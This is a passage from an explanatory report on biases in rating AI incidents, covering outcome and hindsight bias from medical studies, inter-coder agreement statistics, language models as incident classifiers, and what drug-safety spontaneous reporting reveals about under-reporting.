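Supervisors of trainee doctors showed a similar bias in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, by van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025). In each of six cases, a trainee settled on one diagnosis without testing for a plausible alternative. One trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia and never considered a blood clot in the lung. The 62 supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25, below the Dutch pass mark of 6, when the alternative turned out to be right.

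The supervisors' written comments showed little sign of this, since about 97% of their points were about the trainee's reasoning rather than what happened to the patient. Someone who checked an incident rating by reading the rater's explanation could easily miss an outcome bias.

*Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker and more selective effect. Its 212 participants included members of the public, healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety or investigations. Each participant read accounts of three hospital incidents, with an investigator's findings. The researchers varied only the patient's outcome.

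| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| How responsible the staff were | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How important it was to investigate | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| How avoidable the incident was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

Responsibility ratings rose by about a quarter of a point between no harm and death. Ratings of the importance of investigating rose more, but this is not obviously a bias, since it makes sense for a hospital with limited staff to look into deaths first. Avoidability ratings did not rise at all, possibly because every participant already knew that something had gone wrong and had read an account of the causes. The same is true of anyone who rates entries in an incident database. The step from "no incident" to "incident" may therefore affect judgments of foreseeability more than the step from a near miss to a death, but Lea and colleagues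 did not test the first step.

### When the outcome has little effect, or the opposite one

The headache case suggests one limit on the bias. The doctors put the chance of a bad outcome between 7% and 8% whichever ending they read. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors all knew the complication was rare, so a patient who suffered it looked unlucky rather than badly treated. Outcomes may also matter less when the care is clearly excellent.

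Learning the outcome of a case may change how people read the evidence more than it changes what they would do. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used focus groups in which doctors discussed a psychiatric case. Halfway through, the doctors learned that it had ended in suicide, homicide or no adverse event. According to preliminary results (n = 10), they kept the treatment plans they had already favoured, but those who heard of a homicide began to stress passages about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before.

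In Groß and Bayen's *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), knowing the outcome made events seem less foreseeable. The researchers asked 91 people to imagine themselves in 16 everyday situations and rate how foreseeable the outcome was, from 0 to 100, before and after hearing it. The ratings fell by 12.6 points on average, and by more after bad outcomes. The participants had mostly expected things to go well, and they heard no explanation of why things had gone badly.

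People who rate AI incidents are usually outsiders, and news stories tend to give a cause, which can make an event seem inevitable. These raters therefore seem more likely to overestimate how foreseeable an incident was. Engineers reviewing a failure of their own product might underestimate it.

The wording of the question can also affect ratings. In the heart case, Aiyer and colleagues asked how responsible the physician was for the decision to operate, and the rating was higher after a success (5.88 out of 7) than after a failure (5.23). Lea and colleagues asked how responsible staff were for causing an incident, and the rating rose with harm. A bad outcome could therefore raise or lower the rating in a database field called "responsibility", depending on how each rater understood the term.

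### Which AI incident labels are most exposed

None of these experiments used AI incidents, so their findings apply to incident databases only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for labels that require raters to imagine what they would have thought or what else might have happened.

Knowing the outcome distorts ratings of realised harm the least, because the outcome is what the rater is supposed to record. Raters can still miss a death that happens weeks after the article appeared, or disagree about psychological harm, but knowing the outcome doesn't cause those problems.

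Knowing the outcome affects ratings of potential harm more than ratings of actual harm. Police handcuffed a student after the false gun alarm at Kenwood High School, but nobody after the one at Parkville. The worst plausible result was much the same at both schools, since a false report of a gun can lead to a shooting. A rater who has read about the handcuffs will probably find a shooting easier to imagine at Kenwood. The OECD's monitor faces a related difficulty with hazards, because its language model has to judge whether harm was plausible in events where no harm is known to have occurred.

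Hindsight bias applies most directly to judgments of foreseeability, and almost as directly to labels for causes. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2016) asked 37 physicians to look for cognitive biases, such as jumping to conclusions, in eight case histories. The physicians found about twice as many when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis. People explaining why an AI system failed may likewise find more design faults when the harm was worse.

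Knowing the outcome should not, in principle, affect a system's AI Act tier, because the system's purpose doesn't change when someone gets hurt. But many systems are borderline, including the gun detector, and a rater who knows about the armed search may be more likely to call the detector high-risk.

The abdominal pain case suggests how large the distortion could be. After a bad outcome, 56% of doctors judged the care inadequate, compared with 12% after a good one. Suppose raters reacted the same way to 200 equally well-designed AI systems, of which 100 had seriously harmed someone. They would label 56 of the harmful systems and 12 of the others as badly designed. Bad design would seem almost five times as common among the systems that caused harm, even though they were designed as well as the others. The ratio would be only 1.6 with the figures from the trauma case and close to 1 with those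 from the headache case, so no single correction would fit every kind of incident.

Such errors can make a risk score look more or less accurate than it is, depending on when someone assigned it. If someone assigns the score after the incident, it can agree too well with the severity rating, because knowing about the harm raises both. Assigning the score before the incident prevents this. But if the test uses ratings of potential harm, and raters let the actual outcome influence them, the ratings will partly reflect luck, and an accurate score of potential harm would look worse than it is.

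### Language models that remember the ending

When a language model labels news reports for the MIT tracker or the OECD's monitor, its input includes the outcome. Deleting the outcome may not be enough, because the model's training data may have included other coverage of the same event. For example, if a report described only how a gun detector at a school in Baltimore County flagged a bag of crisps as a gun, a model trained on news from late 2025 could probably still fill in that police handcuffed a student.

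A model is less likely to remember an obscure incident, so deleting the ending would hide the outcome better for little-known incidents than for famous ones. A difference between their ratings could therefore come from the model's memory rather than from the incidents. Changing the names and places helps only if the story is not distinctive, and many of the best-known AI incidents are famous because they are unusual.

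Researchers can check whether a model has memorized incident outcomes by asking it to predict them from the edited text and comparing its accuracy on incidents from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the older ones, it has probably memorized some of them. The safest ratings would come from incidents newer than the model, but this would exclude most of the archive whenever someone switched to the latest model.

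Language models are also easy to test directly for outcome bias. A researcher could give a model the same incident with a harmless ending, a fatal ending or no ending, as Plaum and colleagues did with doctors, and compare the ratings. Many of Baron and Hershey's students admitted to repeating their earlier answers, but a model could not do this if each version went into a separate session. The experiments on people do not establish whether a model would show the effect, or how large it would be.

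### Hiding the outcome from raters

Asking people to ignore the outcome does not work well, although it is the easiest remedy. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still overestimated what they would have known. Reflection did not help the supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' study either. They scored each trainee again after writing their feedback, and the scores did not change significantly.

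Expertise seems to reduce the effect somewhat. Lea and colleagues report weaker effects among their experts, but more of them still recommended some form of punishment when the patient died (ten of 41) than when the patient came to little or no harm (six of 41). In the Dutch study, years of clinical experience made no difference.

Hiding the outcome is more promising. McNutt, Abrams and Hasler (2005), in *Diagnosing Diagnostic Mistakes*, recommend it for anyone who classifies medical errors. In one of their examples, doctors treated a 62-year-old woman with crushing chest pain for a possible heart attack, but she died of a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. A commentator called this an error, partly because her chest X-ray showed a small calcium deposit, although the published image had to be magnified before readers could see it. McNutt and colleagues argue that nobody should call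 the case an error until trained observers who do not know the outcome have spotted the deposit and made the right diagnosis.

Researchers could test whether an AI failure that looks obvious afterwards was foreseeable before launch. They could give outside reviewers the documents that existed at that point and count how many reviewers name the hazard. The documents should also cover systems with no known incident, or the reviewers will assume that every system failed somehow.

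McNutt and colleagues also calculate how many other patients might have been harmed by the checks needed to catch the torn aorta. They assume at most one such patient for every 250 whose chest pain comes from a blocked or narrowed heart artery. If checking everyone for a tear delayed treatment and caused deaths or heart attacks in 1% of the others, it would harm two or three patients for each one it saved. A reviewer who starts from the patient who died can easily forget them. Similarly, someone reviewing a school shooting in which a detector missed the gun might call for a more sensitive setting without counting the extra armed searches of students carrying snacks.

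The outcome is harder to hide from raters in incident records than in invented medical cases. The headline often reveals it, so someone has to write a version that leaves it out. That person knows what happened and has to choose which facts to keep, and Fischhoff's students judged different facts to be relevant depending on the outcome they had read. The journalist who wrote the original article had already made a similar choice.

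Documents written before the event, such as test results, manuals, risk assessments and earlier complaints, avoid this problem. But many are confidential, and developers have reasons to describe their products favourably. The documents also omit whatever nobody thought to examine. The dosing tool's test report would not mention confusion between units, so a reviewer would have to notice the omission. If few reviewers did, that would be some evidence that the fault was hard to foresee.

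Hiding the outcome from raters also removes useful information, since a death can reveal a hazard that nobody had imagined. Raters could therefore rate potential harm before they learn the outcome and again afterwards, and the database could publish both ratings. The difference would reflect both what raters learned from the outcome and bias, but users could see how large it was. Realised harm has to be rated from the full record, preferably by someone else, because a rater who has just recorded a death can no longer judge the design without knowing the outcome.

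## Whether coders agree on harm type and severity

Coders, the people or programs that label incidents, can disagree about the type and severity of harm even when they do not know how an incident ended. A validation study usually needs both labels, because the type of harm determines which incidents count for or against a risk score and the severity determines how much each one counts. Coders choose the labels from a taxonomy, which is a list of categories with definitions.

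### What coders have to decide

Several taxonomies are in use, and they leave different decisions to the coder.

| Taxonomy | What the coder decides |
|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm | Whether AI harm occurred at all, whether it was tangible or intangible, and whether a tangible harm happened, nearly happened or could still happen |
| GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures) | What the system was for, which technique it used and which technical failure led to the harm |
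| AIAAIC | The type of harm and the group affected |
| MIT causal | Whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment |
| MIT domain | Which of 7 risk domains and 24 subdomains fits best |
| OECD (AIM) | Whether the event was an incident or a hazard, and the type and severity of harm |

The first taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires a direct link between the AI's behaviour and the harm. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The paper excludes this case because the train's AI did not contribute to the crash. CSET's version of the taxonomy for the AI Incident Database (AIID) also excludes simple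 statistical formulas, such as one that underestimated kidney disease in Black patients. Coders who disagree about which incidents qualify end up with different sets of incidents before they classify any harm.

GMF coders have a harder task because they must infer a technical cause from press reports that rarely describe the technology. They therefore mark each answer as "known" or "potential" and save the passage that supports it (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The taxonomy does not suit incidents without a technical failure, such as a deepfake that works as its maker intended.

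The same event can get different labels under different taxonomies. For the false gun alarm at Kenwood High School, the OECD's monitor recorded psychological harm and harm to rights. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, classed the harm to the student as a loss of autonomy and ruled out physical harm because the student had no bodily injury. Both choices are reasonable, but the incident would count as evidence for a psychological harm risk score in one dataset and not in the other.

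CSET's framework did not originally cover severity, which Hoffmann and Frase left to future work. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT tracker added a severity scale for ten kinds of harm, adapted from CSET's categories. The levels are not meant to be equivalent across categories, so a 3 for privacy may be much less serious than a 3 for physical harm. Adding the ten ratings would give a total with no clear meaning.

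### Agreement beyond chance

If one answer is much more common than the others, two coders can agree on most records without being good at the task. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them at random.

An English study of prison healthcare shows how large the correction can be. McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, asked general practitioners (GPs) to look for avoidable harm in prisoners' medical records. In 3,447 cases that two GPs reviewed independently, they agreed 92.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.17). If both GPs reported harm equally often, these figures imply roughly the following counts:

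| | Second GP: harm | Second GP: no harm |
|---|---|---|
| First GP: harm | 23 | 122 |
| First GP: no harm | 123 | 3,179 |

Both GPs nearly always answered "no harm", so they would have agreed about 91.9% of the time by chance. Of the 268 cases in which at least one GP saw harm, they agreed on only 23. A GP who answered "no harm" every time would have agreed with a colleague in about 96% of cases, which is more often than the two GPs agreed with each other.

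McFadzean and colleagues also compared the GPs' judgments with their own team's in 335 cases. Agreement was lower, at 69.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.37. Harm was much more common in these cases, and chance agreement was only about 51%. The GPs often reported harm where the team saw poor care that had not hurt anyone.

Kappa can also mislead, because it falls when harm is rare even if the coders are just as skilled. Suppose two coders each recognise 80% of real harms and wrongly report harm in 2% of harmless records. Kappa is about 0.67 if 30% of the records involve harm, but about 0.35 if only 2% do. A difference in kappa between two datasets may therefore reflect how common harm is rather than how well the coders judged it.

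Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, which makes little sense for severity. Weighted kappa takes the size of the disagreement into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

With quadratic weights, the most common choice, each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the two ratings. Ratings of 2 and 3 add 1 to the total, and ratings of 1 and 4 add 9.

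Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement in alpha is based on the pooled labels from all coders rather than each coder's own mix of labels. Alpha works with more than two coders, with missing labels, and with ordered or unordered categories. By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

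### Published figures for AI

Few researchers have published figures on how well coders agree about AI harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative compared the labels that the two experts in its pilot gave before their discussion. Jiao and colleagues had two coders label a random sample of 150 of their incidents before resolving disagreements.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) studied imagined harms instead of incidents. It introduced a tool that suggests possible harms to people designing applications with language models. Three of seven raters judged each of the 989 harms that participants had thought of or selected. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), three coders applied a new taxonomy to five AI security incidents.

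| Study | What coders judged | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of ten kinds of harm | 10 incidents, 100 ratings | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | EU AI Act tier | 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm category | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether the incident needs a worst-case flag | 150 incidents | Kappa 0.58 |
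| Wang and colleagues | Severity of imagined harms | 989 harms | Weighted kappa 0.09 |
| Wang and colleagues | Likelihood of imagined harms | 989 harms | Weighted kappa 0.14 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | All fields of a security report | 5 incidents | Jaccard index 0.71 |

The last figure, a Jaccard index, is not comparable with the others because it does not correct for chance. It is the number of labels that coders share divided by the number that any of them used. The coders disagreed most about harm, and Bieringer and colleagues note that two of the three had much less background in that area.

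Judging by these figures, coders seem to agree more on the type of harm than on its severity, although no study has compared the two using the same coders and incidents. Jiao and colleagues' coders belonged to the research team, which had tried out the categories on an earlier set of incidents. Outsiders with only the written definitions would probably agree less. Jiao and colleagues also do not say whether the software they used to calculate alpha, which converted category names into numbers, treated those numbers as unordered labels. If it treated them as a scale, it would have arbitrarily counted some confusions between categories as worse than others.

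The two coders had the most trouble separating violations of contextual norms, such as putting a chatbot for adults in an app full of children, from failures to comply with regulations. These are the two most common failure modes in the data excluding malicious use, with 398 and 227 incidents, so the gap between them is uncertain. But both belong to the broader group of deployment failures, so moving an incident from one to the other would not change that group's total of 779. A test that used only the broader groups would therefore avoid this problem.

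Neither Hoffmann and Frase nor Paeth and colleagues give an agreement statistic for CSET's taxonomy. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience for viewers, while others might see emotional harm to the fans or the referee. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced such disagreements but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal backgrounds.

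Jiao and colleagues took some of their incidents from AIAAIC, but their alpha measures agreement on their own categories, so it provides no evidence about the reliability of AIAAIC's labels.

### Harm ratings in hospitals

Hospitals have rated the severity of incidents for much longer, but their staff do not agree reliably either. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked 287 Korean nurses to rate nine written scenarios on a seven-level scale, from a hazard that had not yet caused an error to an event that may have contributed to a death. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.21 for the level of harm and 0.28 for how long the harm would last.

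The nurses agreed most when the harm was obvious. For surgery on the wrong part of the body, 71% chose the highest level of harm. For a mislabelled specimen, 38% chose moderate harm, 23% severe harm and 36% the highest level. A mislabelled specimen can lead to anything from a repeated test to the wrong operation, so the nurses may have disagreed about which consequences to count.

Lee and colleagues attribute the low agreement to insufficient training. Nearly all the nurses had some patient safety training, but only 63% reported that it covered how to grade incidents. Two earlier studies of a five-level American scale found kappas of 0.45 and 0.48. The raters in one were quality and safety managers, who probably had more practice, but the other used relatively inexperienced staff. The simpler scale may also have improved agreement.

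The MIT experts' 0.31 does not clearly show better agreement than the nurses' 0.21. The nurses' figure is Fleiss' kappa, which counts "severe" and "moderate" as a complete mismatch, while the MIT figure counts near agreement as partial agreement. The tasks also differed, because the nurses rated one overall level of harm and the experts rated ten kinds of harm separately.

Better agreement is possible. In *Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021), two researchers rated the level of harm that patients described in complaints to a London hospital, with a weighted kappa of 0.63 for 101 events. The scale had concrete boundaries, such as whether the patient needed further treatment, and the coders left out complaints with too little information. Incident databases could do the same, but many AI incidents would then have no severity rating.

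### When a language model matches the human baseline

The MIT team concluded that language models can classify incidents about as consistently as experts. For severity, several models, without any changes to their instructions, met or exceeded the level of agreement between two experts. But the experts' weighted kappa was only 0.31, so a model can match that level and still give many incidents a severity that either expert would reject.

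The comparison also favours the models, because the team compared the experts with each other but compared each model with the labels the experts agreed on after discussion. Those labels should contain less error than one person's. If they behave like an average of two raters, a model only as skilled as one expert would be expected to score about 0.38 against them, and so would appear to beat the baseline of 0.31.

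Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that most clearly exceeded the severity baseline, but it had the lowest average consistency across the five classification schemes, at 69%. This is a reason to doubt that exceeding the baseline is strong evidence that a model is dependable. The 69% also covers labels other than severity, so it does not prove that the model's severity ratings were bad.

With the original instructions, four of the eight models agreed with the experts on AI Act tiers less often than expected by chance. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning, especially where the models disagreed with the experts, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline, but the test used the same ten incidents that had inspired the clarifications.

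This can easily exaggerate an improvement. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of labelling any given incident correctly, and six new versions of the instructions don't change that. With each version, the model has about a 17% chance of labelling at least eight of ten incidents correctly. If the results were independent, there would be a 67% chance of this happening with at least one version. Results for similar instructions on the same incidents are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but the best of several versions would still tend to look better than it is.

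The clarifications may well have helped, since instructions can explain how the Act defines its tiers. Measuring how much they helped requires new incidents, and the team plans to keep a separate set of human-labelled incidents for this purpose.

Other checks have been less favourable to models. In 2025 Mylius estimated from spot checks that the tracker's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and by more in some. Differences were more common for qualitative harms than for quantified ones, such as financial losses. Bieringer and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.55 between ChatGPT's labels and those of human coders, compared with 0.71 among the humans. Both results probably come from older models, so they are poor evidence about current ones.

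### How unreliable ratings hide a valid score

Random disagreement between raters makes a good risk score look worse. Spearman's formula gives the size of the effect if the reliability of the ratings is known. With quadratic weights, kappa is close to an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability, so 0.31 can serve as a rough estimate of the reliability of one rater. If the score itself contains no random error and its true correlation with severity is 0.7, then:

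observed correlation = 0.7 × √0.31 ≈ 0.39

A researcher might dismiss a correlation of 0.39 as weak. At the usual 5% significance level, a study would also need about 49 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 14 for a correlation of 0.7.

Averaging several raters reduces the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters, where *r* is the reliability of one:

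reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.31, it takes about nine raters to reach a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation would then be about 0.63. The table applies both formulas to other figures from this section.

| Ratings | Reliability of one rater | A true correlation of 0.7 appears as | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of imagined harms | 0.09 | 0.21 | 41 |
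| Severity in the MIT pilot | 0.31 | 0.39 | 9 |
| AI Act tier in the MIT pilot | 0.56 | 0.52 | 4 |
| Harm in hospital complaints | 0.63 | 0.56 | 3 |

These figures hold only if the extra raters are as good as the first ones, their errors are independent of each other and of the risk score, and the new incidents vary in severity about as much as the old ones. If all the incidents in a study were serious, they would differ less in severity, and reliability would fall. A noisy risk score would lower the correlation further. If the score had a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation would be 0.35 instead of 0.39.

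The estimate of 0.31 is uncertain. It combines ten kinds of harm, and its 100 ratings come from only ten incidents, so they are not independent. A study would need four raters if the true reliability were 0.5, but 36 if it were 0.1.

Noisy ratings can also hide differences between groups. Wang and colleagues found that people who had used their tool could think of more harms, but the average severity of those harms did not change significantly. They averaged three ratings for each harm, which would raise the reliability from 0.09 to only about 0.23. With ratings this unreliable, the study could have missed a real increase in severity.

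Wang and colleagues also argue that more raters would not solve the problem, because people judge harm differently depending on their backgrounds, and so some disagreement is not error. Their seven raters, four of whom also wrote the paper, all had experience in responsible AI. Averaging the ratings of forty-one such raters might give a very stable result, but it would reflect the opinion of specialists, and the people a system harms might judge the harm differently. This objection is stronger for humiliation or loss of trust than for a broken leg or a financial loss, which coders can check against a record.

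### How shared errors inflate agreement

The errors discussed so far are independent, and they make both agreement and validity look worse. But coders can also share errors because they all read the same misleading article, follow the same poor rule or know the same tragic outcome. Shared errors can make both agreement and validity look better.

Suppose 30% of the variation in severity ratings comes from real severity, 50% from the tone of press coverage that every coder has read, and 20% from individual quirks. If these three parts are unrelated, any two coders' ratings will correlate at 0.8. A researcher could easily take this as a sign of good data, even though most of the agreement comes from the tone of the coverage.

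Suppose a risk score is unrelated to real severity, but half of its variation comes from press coverage that both the assessor and the coders read. The score will correlate with one coder's ratings at 0.5. Averaging many coders' ratings removes their individual quirks but leaves the effect of the coverage, so the false correlation rises to about 0.56. Correcting for unreliability with Spearman's formula would raise it by the same amount.

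Language models make this problem more likely. Running one model nine times removes only the random variation in its answers, so it is not equivalent to using nine raters. Different models may also share errors, since they learn from much of the same text. The MIT tracker has one safeguard against the tone of articles. Mylius explains that the model first extracts the reported harms, then rates their severity in a separate step without the original commentary, which had contributed to wrong classifications. This would not help if the article had left out a harm or exaggerated the consequences of one.

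How severe an incident appears can depend heavily on who reports it. In the London hospital study, Van Dael and colleagues found 446 events that both a patient and a staff member had reported. Their accounts of the harm correlated at only 0.42, and patients described greater harm in 60% of cases. Of the 78 events in which patients reported major harm or death, staff had recorded 69% as low harm, no harm or a near miss.

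The comparison does not establish whether staff or patients were right. Staff may play down harm because they fear blame, and patients may blame staff unfairly or attribute an unavoidable complication to poor care. But two coders who read only the staff reports could agree almost perfectly without learning that the patients gave a different account. Coders of AI incidents often have the same problem, because many incidents have only one press report.

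## What drug safety learned from voluntary reports

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete, one-sided reports since the 1960s, when governments began collecting doctors' suspicions about medicines after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects. A spontaneous report is an unsolicited account of a suspected side effect from a clinician, patient or manufacturer. These reports pass through much the same filters as AI incident records, but regulators hold tens of millions of them, and researchers have sometimes compared them with systematic counts of reactions in groups of patients. Researchers therefore know much more about what is missing from drug reports than about what is missing from AI incident records.

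### From a patient to a global database

In the United States, patients and doctors can voluntarily report a suspected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, or to the drug's manufacturer. A manufacturer that receives a report must forward it to the FDA, according to De's *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*. Most reports reach the agency this way. In FDA's *Reports Received and Reports Entered into FAERS by Year* (2015), only 34,246 of the 1.2 million reports entered in 2014 came directly to the agency.

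The report then goes into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Since March 2026 the public has been able to search FAERS through a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which the FDA is also using to replace several older databases. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System*, counted 32.8 million FAERS reports on the day the platform opened.

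The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the EU's equivalent, EudraVigilance, which receives reports from national authorities and companies. Each case covers one patient and can have several reports because doctors send updates. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives a total of 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases. Nearly two thirds of the reports that arrived in 2025 came from outside the European Economic Area, so a report of the rash in Ohio could be in EudraVigilance too.

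Both systems feed VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains. The database held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to the profile *VigiBase*. The same case of a rash can appear in all three databases, so adding their totals could count it three times.

### Why report counts cannot give incidence

The incidence of a side effect is the share of users who get it in a given period. Calculating it requires the number of reactions and the number of users, and neither can be determined from a count of reports.

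Voluntary reports give the wrong count of drug reactions because many reactions go unreported and some reports describe events that the drug did not cause. People can report a reaction on suspicion alone, and De points out that the real cause may be the patient's disease or another medicine. Some reports date the event before the treatment. Missing details make such errors hard to find. Lakhan found that 38.5% of FAERS reports gave no age, and *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Brazilian study that found only 4.4% of 999 reports complete enough to assess the cause.

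Voluntary report data usually don't include the number of people who took the drug. The UK regulator, the MHRA, warns readers of its report summaries that it has little information about how many people took a medicine without any reaction. The FDA tells users of its data files that they cannot use the reports to estimate a drug's risk or to compare drugs.

The number of reports about a drug depends partly on how likely people are to report its side effects. In Lakhan's list of the most reported products, Humira, an arthritis drug, has 662,612 reports and aspirin has 492,061, although far more people have taken aspirin. Someone who gets an upset stomach from aspirin is unlikely to tell a regulator, while Humira patients see specialists, who have more reason to report. Sales figures could correct for the number of users, but not for this difference in reporting.

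### How many reactions go unreported

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir. It covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. The studies compared spontaneous reports with the reactions that researchers found through closer monitoring in hospitals or general practices, or expected based on that monitoring.

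The share of reactions that are reported varies far too much for regulators to multiply every count by about 17, which would work only if 6% were always reported. The first four rows below come from Hazell and Shakir's review and from studies that Aung and colleagues summarise.

| Reactions | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Median of 37 studies | 6% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis (large areas of skin die and peel off), Canada, 674 cases | 4% |
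| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre, 81 patients | 71.6% |
| Life-threatening allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs, Australian hospitals, 222 cases | 43.7% |
| Reactions to a glaucoma eye drop, Latin America | 0.006% |
| Reactions to artificial tears, Latin America | 0.0036% |

Even serious events can go unreported, as the Canadian figure shows. The Australian rates are much higher, but the allergy study counted reports to the hospitals' own systems, which are easier to report to than a national database.

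The eye-drop figures come from Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They worked for the manufacturer, which had received 75 reports on the glaucoma drop for 195 million daily doses sold. When the company telephoned 246 Peruvian patients three times over 60 days, the patients described 94 reactions, about 17,000 times as many per dose as the company had received in reports.

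That ratio probably exaggerates the problem. Some of the doses sold may never have been used, and if stinging is most common in the first weeks of treatment, a 60-day rate is too high for people who have used the drops for years. All 94 reactions were mild, and few patients would report a stinging eye unless somebody called to ask.

The comparison is more useful for showing which reactions were reported. Eye irritation accounted for 76 of the 94 reactions in the telephone survey but only 19 of the 75 reports. By these figures, other reactions were about 12 times as likely as eye irritation to be reported to the company. Reactions not listed on the product's label were also over-represented, making up 25% of the reports but 3% of the reactions in the survey.

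### Who reports, and what they leave out

Doctors' explanations fit this pattern. In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, physicians' reasons for not reporting a reaction included that it was already well known (76% of physicians) and that it was too trivial (71%). Serious, unknown reactions to new drugs were the most likely to be reported. So a count of reports can underestimate a common harm because it is well known, much as journalists lose interest in voice-cloning scams after many similar cases.

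Some reactions go unreported because nobody recognises them, and a legal duty to report would not help with those. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 50 of 132 health professionals admitted not always reporting suspected reactions. Among the 55 who had never reported one, 43 said they would have if they had noticed any.

Patients and doctors also report different things. Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues (2021) found in *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* that 79% of German physicians' reports on children met the legal definition of serious, compared with 53% of consumers' reports. That definition covers outcomes such as death, hospital treatment and lasting disability, so weeks of severe nausea at home may not qualify.

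Some patients are also more likely to report than others. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies. The evidence on age was inconsistent, but three of the studies found that people with more education were more likely to report. A drug used mostly by less educated patients could therefore look safer than an equally safe one used mostly by graduates.

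### New drugs and the Weber effect

Reports on a new drug often rise for a year or two after launch and then decline. This pattern is called the Weber effect, after J. C. P. Weber, who described it for anti-inflammatory painkillers in the 1980s. The usual explanation is that doctors watch a new drug closely and lose interest once its side effects are familiar.

*Diverging Safety Signals* looked for the effect in EU reports on three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles. Reports on nusinersen peaked at the end of its second year and then fell by about 16% a year. The other two drugs did not follow this pattern, and reports on risdiplam kept rising. Some patients may have switched from nusinersen to another drug, so the decline need not mean that doctors had lost interest in reporting.

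Regulation can also produce an early peak in reports. In Japan, drug company representatives visit health professionals every two to four weeks during a drug's first six months, according to *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*. Reports could easily fall when the visits become less frequent, even if the number of reactions stayed the same.

Sometimes the reactions themselves become rarer. Japanese researchers studied iguratimod, an arthritis drug, under all-case surveillance, in which the manufacturer tries to follow every patient who receives the drug. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* reports that reactions were most frequent just after launch and then declined, and that this decline was unrelated to the number of patients on treatment. The study attributes the decline to warnings and other safety measures. Closer attention in the first months may have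 contributed to the pattern, but all-case surveillance depends much less on a doctor's decision to report than voluntary reporting does.

An analyst therefore cannot correct for a drug's age by subtracting a standard amount from its early reports, because some drugs have no peak to remove, and for others the correction would hide a real improvement.

### Warnings, lawsuits and new rules

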